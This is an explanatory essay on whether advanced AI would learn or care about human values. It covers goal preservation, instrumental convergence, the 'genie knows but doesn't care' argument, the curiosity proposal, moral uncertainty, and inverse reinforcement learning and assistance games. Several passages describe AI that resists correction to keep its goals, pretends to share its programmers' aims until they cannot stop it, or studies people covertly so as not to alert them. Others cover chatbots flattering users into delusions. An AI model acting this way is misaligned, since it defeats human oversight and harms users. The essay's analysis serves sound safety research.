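### Why the goal would stay as it is

Even if the mining AI could come to care about the river, it would have a reason not to. Like the agent that learns its programmers meant U\* instead of U, it would judge the change by the goal it already has, and an AI that cares about rivers would produce less copper. Arbital compares this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he foresees that taking it would lead to murders, and he is against murder now.

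Bostrom argues that agents in general have this reason to keep their goals, but he lists exceptions. Suppose the residents will sign a lease only with a partner that values keeping promises for its own sake, and suppose they can inspect the AI's goals. The AI might then adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, because faking it would not pass the inspection. In this case, learning what people value leads the AI to change its own values. But it makes the change because it expects to produce more copper as a result, and the change depends on people being able to inspect its goals.

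### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom argues that some of an AI's behaviour can be predicted even if it could have almost any goal. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, certain intermediate aims help with so many final goals in so many situations that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's goals, becoming smarter, perfecting technology and acquiring resources. Agents will also tend to want many kinds of information because information, like greater intelligence, improves their decisions.

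An agent doesn't need natural curiosity to have a reason to study people. Arbital considers the objection that a paperclip-maker would neglect electromagnetism, having no interest in it, and so lose out to more inquisitive rivals. But anyone who sees that studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips has found a better plan for making them, and a sufficiently intelligent paperclip-maker would find it too. The same reasoning applies to studying people, or to pretending to be nice to them.

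Bostrom's five aims don't include studying people, but his thesis gives an agent reason to do so if people can affect whether it succeeds, as they can with any AI that runs on their hardware and that they can turn off. The thesis also assumes that the agent's goals extend some way into the future. An AI that cared only about answering the current question well would have little reason to study the people who might shut it down next month. Carlsmith thinks developers should mostly try to avoid giving AI systems long-term goals of their own, beyond what following instructions safely requires.

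### The genie that knows

Before language models, writers on AI safety often pictured a powerful AI as a genie. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, describe a "Golem Genie" that has vast power and recognises only precise specifications. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each endlessly reliving the most pleasurable experience. A natural objection is that a machine able to do this could surely work out that nobody wanted that outcome.

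Soares argues that an AI's understanding of human intentions would not help unless designers also built it to pursue them. He discusses a proposal to train a simple program to recognise happy faces and voices, and then have a powerful AI bring about as many of them as possible. The AI would do best by mass-producing cheap mechanical dolls that the program recognises as happy. It may understand perfectly well that the dolls are not happy people, but it would make them anyway because its goal does not require the faces to belong to anyone.

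Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also worked, made this point in the title of a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) points out that the title is easy to misread. Bensinger's genie cares a great deal about the goal its makers wrote down, but not about what they meant by it.

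Bensinger's argument rests on three premises. The first is that programmers have to specify an AI's aims while it is still simple and they understand human values poorly. The second is that the AI keeps pursuing those aims after it has become far more intelligent. The third is that a better understanding of people changes what the AI does only if it already aims to use that understanding. In a passage that Barnett quotes, Bensinger considers telling the early AI to drop its first values and become friendly once it is smart enough to know what "friendly" means. He answers that someone has to write that instruction in code too, and the early AI has no understanding from which to work out what it means.

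The last premise is hard to dispute for a fixed-goal agent because it nearly follows from having a fixed goal. The middle one fails if developers can keep correcting the AI as it improves, though an agent that wants to keep its goals has a motive to stop them. It may also have a motive to study them. An article from the IEET, an emerging-technology think tank, quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom says that such an AI would care what its programmers meant "only instrumentally". It might find out what they meant in order to pretend to share their aims until they could no longer stop it. The article also warns that accepting this possibility has "significant epistemic costs". If a loyal AI and one that is pretending behave alike, an observer can learn very little from good behaviour about which one they have.

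### Systems that learned about people first

The premise about timing has held up worst. Language models understood ordinary requests well before anyone had built a superintelligence, and Barnett quotes a MIRI researcher who concedes that he and Yudkowsky did not predict this. Barnett explains that a helper can fail you because your instruction doesn't capture what you want, or because the helper doesn't want to follow it. He argues that MIRI's writers had expected both problems to be hard to prevent, and that GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, made the first problem look much easier. He says GPT-4 generally did what people meant and could say which outcomes they would consider good or bad.

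Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict human approval. He said the difficulty lay in getting a standard into an AI's preferences rather than into the part that makes predictions. Another commenter compared consulting GPT-4 about what is good to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers. Adding such a call to any AI takes very little code, but it doesn't make the AI act on the advice.

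The distinction is clear for an agent with a separate goal written into it, but much less clear for a trained model, and this is the best reply to Bensinger. Developers commonly copy a network trained on text and train the copy to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then use the copy's scores to train the original model. Stephen McAleese pointed out in the same discussion that the scoring copy therefore starts with everything the original had learned about people. The training signal comes from the same source as the model's understanding, which fits Carlsmith's suggestion that ideas the model learned early, like honesty, may shape its motives. Unlike the programmers in Bensinger's argument, these developers don't have to define those ideas in code.

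Carlsmith adds that good behaviour has carried over fairly well to situations unlike those in training. He complains that people who worry about alignment count the failures as evidence and ignore the successes. He also doubts that a safe AI needs motives that match ours exactly. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it makes mistakes no human would. Similarly, an AI that refuses to deceive people or seize power could be safe with rather strange motives, as long as it keeps refusing in the situations it actually meets. But he accepts that an AI with some long-term goal might look for the nearest harmful plan that its scruples don't rule out, and he thinks relying on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives would be extremely dangerous.

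Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time isn't necessarily 95 per cent nice, because it could have many different reasons for acting that way. Vojta Kovarik, another commenter on Barnett's essay, put the disagreement in a form that researchers could test. He accepts that current models care about people's preferences, but asks whether they would still care if they were much more powerful and ran for a long time. He would be more hopeful if developers could train a model that users couldn't talk out of its rules, without relying on separate filters.

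Some evidence suggests that trained models also have a gap between knowing and caring. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in August 2025, collects press reports of chatbots that encouraged users' delusions and in some cases told people to stop taking psychiatric medication. The same chatbots, if asked in the abstract, would say it is wrong to flatter someone who is losing touch with reality. One man escaped his delusion partly by consulting a second chatbot, which at once called the first one's claims baseless. When *New York Times* journalists tested the second chatbot, they got it to encourage delusions too.

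One would expect this from a system that knows and doesn't care, but also from one that recognises the danger at the start of a conversation and loses sight of it as the conversation drifts. Training did change the behaviour. OpenAI reported that, on prompts designed to provoke flattery, flattering replies fell from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent with GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares expected such improvements and regard them as treating a symptom.

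### Acting on the best reading of a request

Perhaps developers could avoid the whole problem by training a system to do whatever its user most plausibly means. That goal would give the system its own reason to find out what the user wants. Within the limits of the request, it would behave more like a value learner than like the mining AI.

The weakness of this reply is that most of the people an AI affects did not make the request. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, propose measuring how far AI agents depart from what a reasonable person would take a request to mean. They distinguish agents that misread a request from agents that read it correctly but fulfil it with no regard for anything else. If someone asks for a ticket to a popular concert, an agent of the second kind might rent servers and pose as millions of buyers in the online queue. It understands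 its user perfectly, but it treats everyone else in the queue as the mining AI treats the town.

Schneier and Raghavan would count this as a failure to do what the user meant, because a reasonable person who asks for a ticket assumes the buyer won't cheat. That brings other people's interests back into the request, but only as far as the user is decent. Their ticket example is hypothetical, and they propose the measure because no major benchmark yet tests for this.

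### When it would not look

The mining AI wanted to know about the residents only because they could reduce its copper output. Suppose it gets better at dealing with blockades, so that resistance would cut the new pit's yield to 90 units instead of 60. Without any research, the AI can now expect 105 units on average from the new pit, and finding out what the residents value would add only 5. Once the new pit would yield at least 100 units however much they resisted, the AI would open it whatever it learned, so the information would add nothing. An AI that studies people only for what they can do to it therefore has less reason to study them as it grows more powerful, which is also when they most need its consideration.

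Bostrom warns against relying on this kind of motive. Someone might arrange things so that an AI serves its goal best by promoting human welfare, but its behaviour would change as soon as the arrangement no longer held. He compares agents that stop needing knowledge to the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

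If the mining AI is already fairly sure of the answer, it gains little from asking, just like the confident Rob. If it thought there was a 95 per cent chance that the residents would accept the new pit, checking would be worth at most 2 units to it, so it would skip a survey that used up 3 units and act on its assumption.

Good's theorem implies that free information is harmless, but Bostrom notes that the usual models assume other agents cannot see what the agent is doing. Asking people what they would object to may alert them to a plan they would oppose. If a survey raised the chance of resistance from 50 to 70 per cent, the mining AI would average 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 100 = 106 units after running it, so the answer would be worth 6 units instead of 10. Reading the residents' old letters to the local newspaper would not alert them. An agent of this kind may therefore learn a great deal about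 people but avoid asking them anything.

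## Would an AI ask whether people matter?

The mining AI never considers whether the residents matter apart from the copper, and a value learner is built to assume that people matter. Some people hope that designers could leave the question open, and that an advanced AI would investigate it and conclude that people do matter, perhaps because it finds them too interesting to lose or discovers that they have moral standing.

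### The curiosity proposal

Elon Musk has argued since 2023 that an advanced AI's interest in humanity would protect us. When he launched the AI company xAI that July, he said that the safest AI would be maximally curious and truth-seeking. In *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, Shin (2023) quotes him as saying that a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than "not humanity". He added that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than we are. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would then have to decide whose morality to use.

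Musk gave a fuller version of this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He argued that a mind that wants to understand the universe has to exist and be curious, so it would want intelligence to spread and to last. It would also want to see where humanity goes next. Wiping people out would free enough resources for only a tiny number of extra robots, all much alike, and would lose the information about how humanity might have developed. Musk does not expect people to stay in charge. He compares our position to that of chimpanzees, which humans could exterminate but instead protect in reserves. He says all this is only probable.

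He still held this view in an interview broadcast in October 2026. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese version of the conversation, he said developers should build curiosity about the universe deep into a model. He warned that making it accept contradictory claims as true could drive it to something like madness.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks who also works on "artificial curiosity", expects AIs to lose interest in people eventually. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said that AIs would be fascinated by people until they understood life and civilisation. Later they would find one another more interesting and move into space, where there is a billion times more sunlight. He does not think they would kill us, because people are much smarter than frogs and have not wiped them out. In BCG's *Looking into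 the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he made the same argument about ants.

But frogs survive mostly in ponds that nobody wants to drain. Schmidhuber grants that humans have accidentally exterminated many species, including some they never knew about.

### Interesting compared with what?

Scott Alexander replied to Musk in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that scientists find fruit flies fascinating, but their interest does little to help the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, but once they knew, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. An AI might also learn more efficiently by dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest.

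*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, generalises the point with an AI that loves symmetry. Such an AI could rearrange people's atoms into far more symmetrical objects, so it would not need to keep people for their rough symmetry or for the many car wheels they make. Even if its idea of symmetry ranked people unusually high, it would do better by cloning the most symmetrical person alive and storing the clones with as few resources as possible. Humans have no better source of eggs than hens, and hens have suffered as a result. The pressure to treat them better comes from people who care about hens, not from anyone's wish for eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about an AI that values truth.

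It is harder to dismiss Musk's argument that an AI with a whole galaxy to work with would give up very little by leaving Earth alone, and that humanity has no duplicate elsewhere. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, objected that the AI could turn Earth into something more interesting than us. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, adds that an AI that valued variety would not make identical robots anyway. People would have to be more interesting than anything else it could make from the same matter and energy, not just more interesting than rocks.

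Even if keeping people around took very few resources, the AI would have to keep getting something from them, and whether it did would depend on what kind of curiosity it had. An agent that wanted as few unanswered questions as possible could eliminate a question by destroying its subject. Mowshowitz notes that the easiest answer to where humanity will go is "nowhere". An agent that wanted surprises would prefer random noise, such as coin tosses, to people, because noise never becomes predictable. An agent that valued only improvement in its own predictions could ignore the noise, but it would lose interest in people once it could no longer get better at predicting them, which is close to what Schmidhuber expects.

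Musk's case is strongest if no simulation can show how human civilisation will turn out, so that the only way to know is to let it continue. A curious AI would then have a lasting reason to keep some people alive, but still no reason to spare them from experiments.

Alexander also doubts that developers could choose which kind of curiosity they got. If they reward an AI for exploring jungles and sending probes to Neptune, they reward every version of curiosity that leads to those actions, including versions that turn lethal when the AI has more power. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite an incident with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Its instructions were not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and make antisemitic accusations. The incident is weak evidence about how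 a truly curious AI would behave, but it shows that developers can ask for a trait and not get it.

### Finding out too late

A curious AI might also destroy people before discovering that they were interesting. Whether it would check first depends on what it already believed.

Suppose an AI's only goal is to learn as much as it can. It could clear an inhabited island to build a telescope, which would yield 100 units of knowledge. Leaving the islanders there would yield 300 units if they turn out to be a rich source of knowledge, but only 20 if they don't. The AI could study them first to find out, but this would reduce its total by 5 units.

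If the AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the islanders are a rich source, it should do the study, because it then expects 0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 115 units, compared with 100 from clearing the island at once. If it puts the chance at 1 per cent, the study would add only 2 units on average and use up 5, so the AI clears the island without looking. The break-even point is 2.5 per cent. The AI will therefore look first only if it already suspects that people might be worth more to it than whatever would replace them.

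The AI must also see the loss of the islanders as permanent. If it believed it could recreate them later from their DNA and documents, it would not need to study them now. It must also have no way to keep the knowledge without keeping the people. Suppose the study recorded the islanders in so much detail that simulations would yield 270 of the 300 units. The AI could then run the simulations and also build the telescope, for a total of 370 units. It would study the islanders first and then clear the island anyway, which is roughly what Alexander predicts for the Earth.

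An AI trained on human writing would probably pass the first of these tests, because it would already know that people are complicated. But it would also have read a large part of what there is to learn about them. If interest fades with understanding, a language model starts out closer to losing interest in people than a machine that had just arrived from another planet.

### Would it discover that people matter?

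In the long run, Alexander hopes for an AI that is a superintelligent moral reasoner. People who believed in kindness and freedom but accepted slavery eventually noticed the contradiction, and such an AI might notice contradictions we still miss. He would not start with that kind of AI, because developers first need to be able to make an AI follow orders at all.

Price and Vold, two philosophers at Cambridge, argue that safety seems to call for machines that are morally better than we are. People easily ignore the suffering of strangers, and a superintelligence that did the same would be dangerous to anyone outside its own group. If there is a way to improve morally, superhuman machines should be better than us at finding it. But someone still has to tell them clearly enough what to look for, and people are confused and divided about that.

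A more ambitious hope is that an AI would conclude that people matter without anyone guiding it. This hope combines three claims: that there are moral truths, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would find them, and that it would then act on them.

Patel pointed out to Musk that physicists made real discoveries while working for Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Being good at finding truths about physics therefore does not seem to make anyone's values good. Musk answered that a scientist who is stuck in a system need not believe in it. That may be true of some of them, but a physicist who saw that the regime was evil and helped it anyway would be a counterexample to the third claim, since he knew what was right and did not do it.

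Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* describes the dispute between followers of Hume and of Kant over this claim. According to the essay, Kantians hold that gaining knowledge should change what a rational being wants, and that the desires of all rational beings will eventually converge. It suggests one way this could happen. Every agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with any goal. A superintelligence trying to understand the universe completely might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, which might lead it to abandon its earlier aims.

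The essay claims only that we cannot rule this out until we understand the universe ourselves, which gives us little reason to expect it. The Kantian argument also covers only rational agents with conscious goals and values, and the essay accepts that a short-sighted machine could be extremely effective without being such an agent.

### Working out a goal as moral reasoning

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to show how an AI could be ethical without claiming that moral beliefs can overturn a settled goal. He argues that a complicated goal cannot be settled in advance. An order to maximise paperclips does not specify whether to count staples, clips too small to hold paper, or clips that nobody can ever use because the machine has turned all the paper and people into clips. Programmers cannot answer every such question beforehand, so the AI has to work out the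 rest of its goal itself.

This runs into a problem that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the AI revises its final goal because the goal fails to meet some standard, then meeting that standard was its real goal. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary and the AI has not learned anything. Petersen proposes that the AI look for the version of its goal that coheres best with everything else it believes and aims at, without treating any part as fixed. In his view, coherence guides this search but is too formal to be a goal itself. He thinks people do something similar, as when Scrooge comes to care more about company than money.

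The argument then extends the AI's concern outward in four stages:

1. A coherent agent cooperates with its own future self. Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays fails at this. He would book a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic, knowing that he would cancel it when the day came, so he might have to hire thugs to drag himself there.
2. Software can copy itself and split, so an AI will see no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that carries on its goal.
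3. The same chain of purposes runs back to the AI's designers. What they wanted paperclips for is evidence about what its goal is, and they wanted clips that people could use.
4. No sharp line separates the designers' goals from everyone else's either. So the AI looks for the policy that best reconciles all these goals, and Petersen thinks that this plausibly is ethical reasoning.

The third stage looks weakest. An AI has an obvious reason to want its successors to share its goal, since they will then help achieve it, but it has no such reason to adopt its predecessors' purposes. People who learn what their parents hoped for them do not always feel bound by it. Petersen could reply that an AI with a half-finished goal has nothing better to consult than what its designers meant. But an AI that consults this is already behaving like a value learner, so Petersen would be assuming much of what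 the argument was supposed to show.

Coherence alone would not be enough. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could devote himself to maximising suffering. To exclude this case, Petersen relies on the AI's beliefs about where one agent ends and another begins. But an AI could agree that the boundaries between agents are blurred and still give far more weight to the goals closest to its own.

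Petersen also makes an exception for simple goals. If programmers could define a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the AI would have nothing left to learn and "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. His argument combines six claims, five drawn from Bostrom and one of his own. If the six were independent and each 82 per cent likely, the chance that all of them were true would be about 30 per cent.

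### Evolutionary debunking

An AI that wanted to know what is right would need evidence, and most of its evidence would be human moral opinion. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider arguments that such opinion is no guide to moral truth. In their example, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have any justification for it. Evolutionary debunking arguments replace the pill with natural selection, which shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce. If knowing moral truths did not help with that, our values would match them only by coincidence.

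If every human value is suspect, so is any standard an AI might use to correct the others, and greater intelligence gives it no better starting point. This challenges the claim that intelligence would find moral truths. Dale and Saad think arguments this sweeping are the least plausible, since it can be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up so many beliefs at once. Narrower arguments undercut particular values. Some philosophers have used evolution to argue against selfishness but in favour of impartial benevolence, and others to argue against ranking humans above other animals. An argument that undercuts our beliefs about human moral status could leave an AI with no view about how people compare with AIs.

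We could avoid relying on a coincidence by denying that moral facts are independent of us. The philosopher Sharon Street holds that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from the moral attitudes of those who make moral judgements. But if she is right, the moral facts an AI would discover depend on whose attitudes go into the procedure, and an AI with moral attitudes of its own might have a claim to have its attitudes included.

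An AI would have another reason to doubt its values, because it would know that people had deliberately shaped them. Dale and Saad compare such an AI to someone who rejects a strict upbringing after deciding that their elders influenced them unfairly. They also doubt that developers could hide debunking arguments from a capable system. The premises are scattered through any large collection of text, and an AI that noticed that the arguments were missing might infer that they were good.

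Dale and Saad's case rests on philosophical argument rather than experiments, so it shows how an AI's values could change in this way but doesn't establish how often they would. Debunking a belief also doesn't show that it is false, so an AI that accepted a debunking argument about human worth should become unsure whether people matter rather than conclude that they don't.

### Does being unsure give it a reason to wait?

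Suppose the AI on the island instead aims to do whatever is morally right. The telescope would do 10 units of good, but the AI thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the islanders have moral standing, in which case clearing them away would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected value of clearing the island is 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40, so the AI should leave it alone unless it can first find out whether the islanders have moral standing. If an inquiry would settle the matter but reduce the good done by 1 unit, the expected value of investigating first is 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5. This AI would therefore investigate before acting, even though it is 95 per cent sure that the islanders do not matter.

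This reasoning treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and goes by the average result. Dale and Saad call the approach meta-decision theory and say many regard it as the default. They describe two rivals, and neither would make the AI wait. An agent that follows My Favorite Theory acts on the moral theory it finds most credible, so it would clear the island and ignore the 1,000 units. According to externalism, what an agent should do does not depend on its beliefs or evidence, so its doubts about the islanders give it no reason to hold back. Dale and Saad think both views face serious problems, partly because they are not sensitive enough to what is at stake.

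One problem with meta-decision theory is that it requires comparing values across theories. A theory on which only knowledge matters and a theory on which people matter have no common unit, and the figure of 1,000 units for the harm was an assumption. If the harm were 20 units instead, clearing the island at once would be worth 9, and the AI would skip the inquiry. It would investigate only if it put the harm above 30.

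If the AI thought there was a 50% chance that nothing matters morally, every figure in the calculation would be halved, and inquiry would still be the better option. This holds only because the AI has no aim besides the moral one. If it also wanted the telescope for its own sake, that desire would keep its full weight while the moral reasons lost half of theirs, so doubt about whether there are any moral truths could change its choice.

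Moral uncertainty gives the mining AI no reason to wait, because the residents' moral standing does not affect how much copper it produces. The argument for caution applies only to an agent that already wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, and someone has to give it that aim. Even for such an agent, waiting can do permanent harm. Petersen notes that too much caution about AI could delay a friendly superintelligence that would end famine or cure cancer.

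### If the answer is no

An AI that investigated whether people matter could conclude that they don't. Oxford University Press's essay imagines superintelligences, built to be friendly, that reluctantly set us aside for some higher purpose. It suggests that an AI can only be reliably friendly if it understands from the inside what it is like to suffer or fail. Such an AI would have to be a rational agent, and rational agents are the ones that might converge on values in which people don't count, so trying to make an AI friendly could leave us worse off than not trying.

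Even if an AI concluded that people matter, that might not protect them. A moral theory that values happiness wherever it occurs gives people moral standing, but it could still favour replacing them with happier beings. An AI that wanted to keep us might want us to behave better. Price and Vold worry about life in "a well-curated moral zoo", where machines limit our choices so skilfully that we do not notice.

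Designers could avoid the risk by building in the answer, as Russell's first principle does, but an AI that could never reconsider might also preserve our moral mistakes. Dale and Saad want systems that can respond to debunking arguments but err on the side of changing their values too little. They favor this caution because responding badly to such an argument could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while responding well would not make a dangerous AI safe. They suggest training an AI to seek a human overseer's approval before any high-stakes action.

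They also propose giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. As a test, they suggest setting up three copies of GPT-4 as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. The experimenters would show them fabricated evidence that our belief that early death is bad is an accident of evolution, then ask them to vote on killing someone in return for a slightly larger budget. The experimenters would not tell the models that the person was imaginary, and a single vote against would stop the killing.

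## How can an AI learn what people value by watching them?

An assistant built on the assumption that people matter still has to work out what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by starting with their behaviour and looking for a reward function that would explain it. This is the reverse of ordinary planning, which starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward.

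Usually many reward functions would. Someone who drinks tea every morning may love tea, or dislike coffee, or simply enjoy having something hot to hold. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how earlier researchers dealt with this. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in 2000, worked out which reward functions would make the observed behaviour the best possible, then used a rule of thumb to pick one. In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir kept all the candidates and gave each a probability. Their version has three steps:

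1. List the candidate reward functions and give each one a prior probability.
2. For each candidate, calculate how likely a person with that reward function would be to behave as this person did.
3. Use Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the candidates that made the behaviour likely.

### The noisy-choice model

The second step needs a model of how people choose. If an observer assumed that people always pick the best option, a single slip by Alice could rule out her true reward function for good. Researchers therefore commonly assume that people tend to pick better options but sometimes don't, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The usual formula is the Boltzmann model, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann:

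P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ꜀′ exp(β · r(c′))

Here c is the option the person chose, r is a candidate reward function, and r(c) is the reward it gives to that option. The sum runs over every option c′ the person could have chosen, and exp(x) means e to the power x, where e is about 2.718. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the option with the highest reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing that option.

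*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the formula from the modest assumption that people on average get within some margin of the best available reward and are otherwise as unpredictable as possible. The formula remains the standard model in recent work such as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Suppose Alice picks tea over coffee three times. The observer starts out thinking it equally likely that she prefers tea, with tea worth 1 to her and coffee 0, or that she prefers coffee, with the values reversed. With β set to 2, she picks tea with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 88 per cent, if she prefers it, and only 12 per cent if she prefers coffee. Each choice of tea therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers tea by e², or about 7.4. After three choices the odds are e⁶, or about 403 to 1, and the observer is 99.8 per cent sure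 that she prefers tea.

If Alice takes coffee on the fourth day, the odds drop to about 55 to 1. An observer who assumed she always chooses the drink she prefers would have to reject both hypotheses, since neither can explain her choosing both drinks.

That confidence depends heavily on β, which the observer had to assume. At β = 0.5 the same three cups would give odds of only 4.5 to 1, and at β = 5, more than three million to 1. The confidence also depends on the prior, as it did when Alice grumbled about hotel prices.

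Most behaviour takes more than one step. People don't fill a kettle for its own sake, so an observer who considered only the immediate reward could not explain why they do it. The usual remedy is to replace r(c) with the action's long-run value, which is the total reward the person can expect after taking it, and to multiply the probabilities of the actions in the sequence. The learner can also choose the situation in which the expert gives the next demonstration. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a method that aims to pick the situation that would most reduce the learner's uncertainty.

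After watching, the learner still has several candidate reward functions and must decide how to act. Ramachandran and Amir showed that if it will get no further evidence, it does best to maximise the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. If it can get more evidence, asking might be better than acting on the average, as it was for the unsure Rob.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues saw a flaw in having a robot watch a person, infer their reward function and adopt it. A robot that watched people drink coffee in the morning would learn to want coffee for itself, when people need it to want *them* to have coffee. Russell's first principle avoids this by having the robot serve the person's wants instead of sharing them.

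The other flaw is that the method treats the person as an expert working alone. Making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach the robot. It would learn more if the person explained the steps and showed it where the spare supplies are. It could also ask what the button with the steam symbol does and practice making a few cups under supervision, even if the coffee turned out too bad to drink.

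So they proposed a game with two players, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and which most researchers now call an assistance game. At the start, chance draws a value θ that stands for the person's preferences. Both players know the prior from which it comes, but only the person sees θ itself. In each round both see the state of the world, s, and choose actions a_H (the person's) and a_R (the robot's). Then both receive the same reward:

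R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The person and the robot each try to maximize the total reward over the whole game, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Because they share the reward, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, though the rules don't require either. The off-switch game is a simpler, related game in which the robot either makes a single decision or leaves it to the person.

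In 2014, Alan Fern and colleagues published a model similar to an assistance game. In their model, a helper must infer a person's hidden goal, but the person is treated as part of the environment, like the weather. In an assistance game, the person is a player who can predict how the robot will interpret each action and choose actions with that in mind.

### Why a good teacher does not behave normally

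Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best way for a person to act in front of a learning robot can differ from what they would do alone. In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies, and each acts once. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1.

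A person working alone makes two of whichever item they value more, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this will make 90 more staples if the person makes two staples, 90 more paperclips if they make two paperclips, and 50 more of each if they make one of each. But a person who foresees these responses is choosing between totals of 92 staples, 92 paperclips, and 51 of each.

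Someone with θ = 0.49 likes staples very slightly more. Alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. With the robot's response included, two staples lead to a total of 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9, while one of each leads to 51. They do better by giving up 0.02 now to show the robot that they like both. The full calculation in Hadfield-Menell's dissertation shows that anyone with θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55) should make one of each. The robot's responses are still the best ones to this new behaviour, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

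The example proves that teaching can beat ordinary expert behaviour, but the gain here is small. Averaged over every value of θ, teaching adds about 0.27 to a total of 69.

The gain was much larger in their simulated experiment. A program playing the person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. One version of the program collected as much reward as it could, so it went straight to the best spot and stayed there. The robot learned where that spot was and little else. A second version gave up some reward to visit other good areas too. The researchers measured regret, which is how much reward the robot lost by acting on the reward function it had inferred instead of the true one. They tested 500 random reward functions with three features to learn and 500 with ten. With three features, regret was 11.3 after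 the first version's demonstrations and 0.2 after the second's. With ten, it was 16.1 and 4.3.

The instructive program had access to the robot's learning algorithm, but few people will know which algorithm their household robot uses. Still, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to drift towards demonstrations that teach well. A robot that takes every demonstration at face value could misread these users, since the office worker who makes one of each would seem to have no preference.

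The robot also did worse when it expected too much of the person teaching it. If it assumed the person acted perfectly, they had no way to show which reward function was theirs, because many reward functions have the same best path. The robot learned nothing from watching if it assumed the person acted at random. Regret was lowest when it expected a moderate amount of error.

### When watching reaches a limit

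*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how passive watching can stall, using an example in which a person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants A, but the robot thinks there is only a 25 per cent chance of that.

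She puts her block at the side. The robot assumes she is acting as if alone, so it expects her to make this move every time if she wants A and half the time if she wants B. Her move doubles the odds of A, but this raises its probability to only 40 per cent, so the robot completes shape B. Putting the block on top would have been no better, since that fits only B. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident of B, nothing she does on her turn will stop it from completing B, even if it assumes she is more rational.

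The robot does better if it assumes that she wants to be understood. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top, where it could not be mistaken for a step towards A, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning lets one player infer the other's goal after one action in a class of games where both can independently work out which action should stand for which goal. They confirmed the result in simulated block-building.

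People do not always act to be understood, so a robot that treats ordinary behaviour as communication may infer messages that nobody meant to send. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation studies a robot that helps someone choose between gambles while the person is still learning which pays best. Treating the person's choices purely as signals could achieve the best possible learning, but it could also fail arbitrarily badly if the person and the robot assumed different codes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their kind of robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome even when the robot's model of them is wrong.

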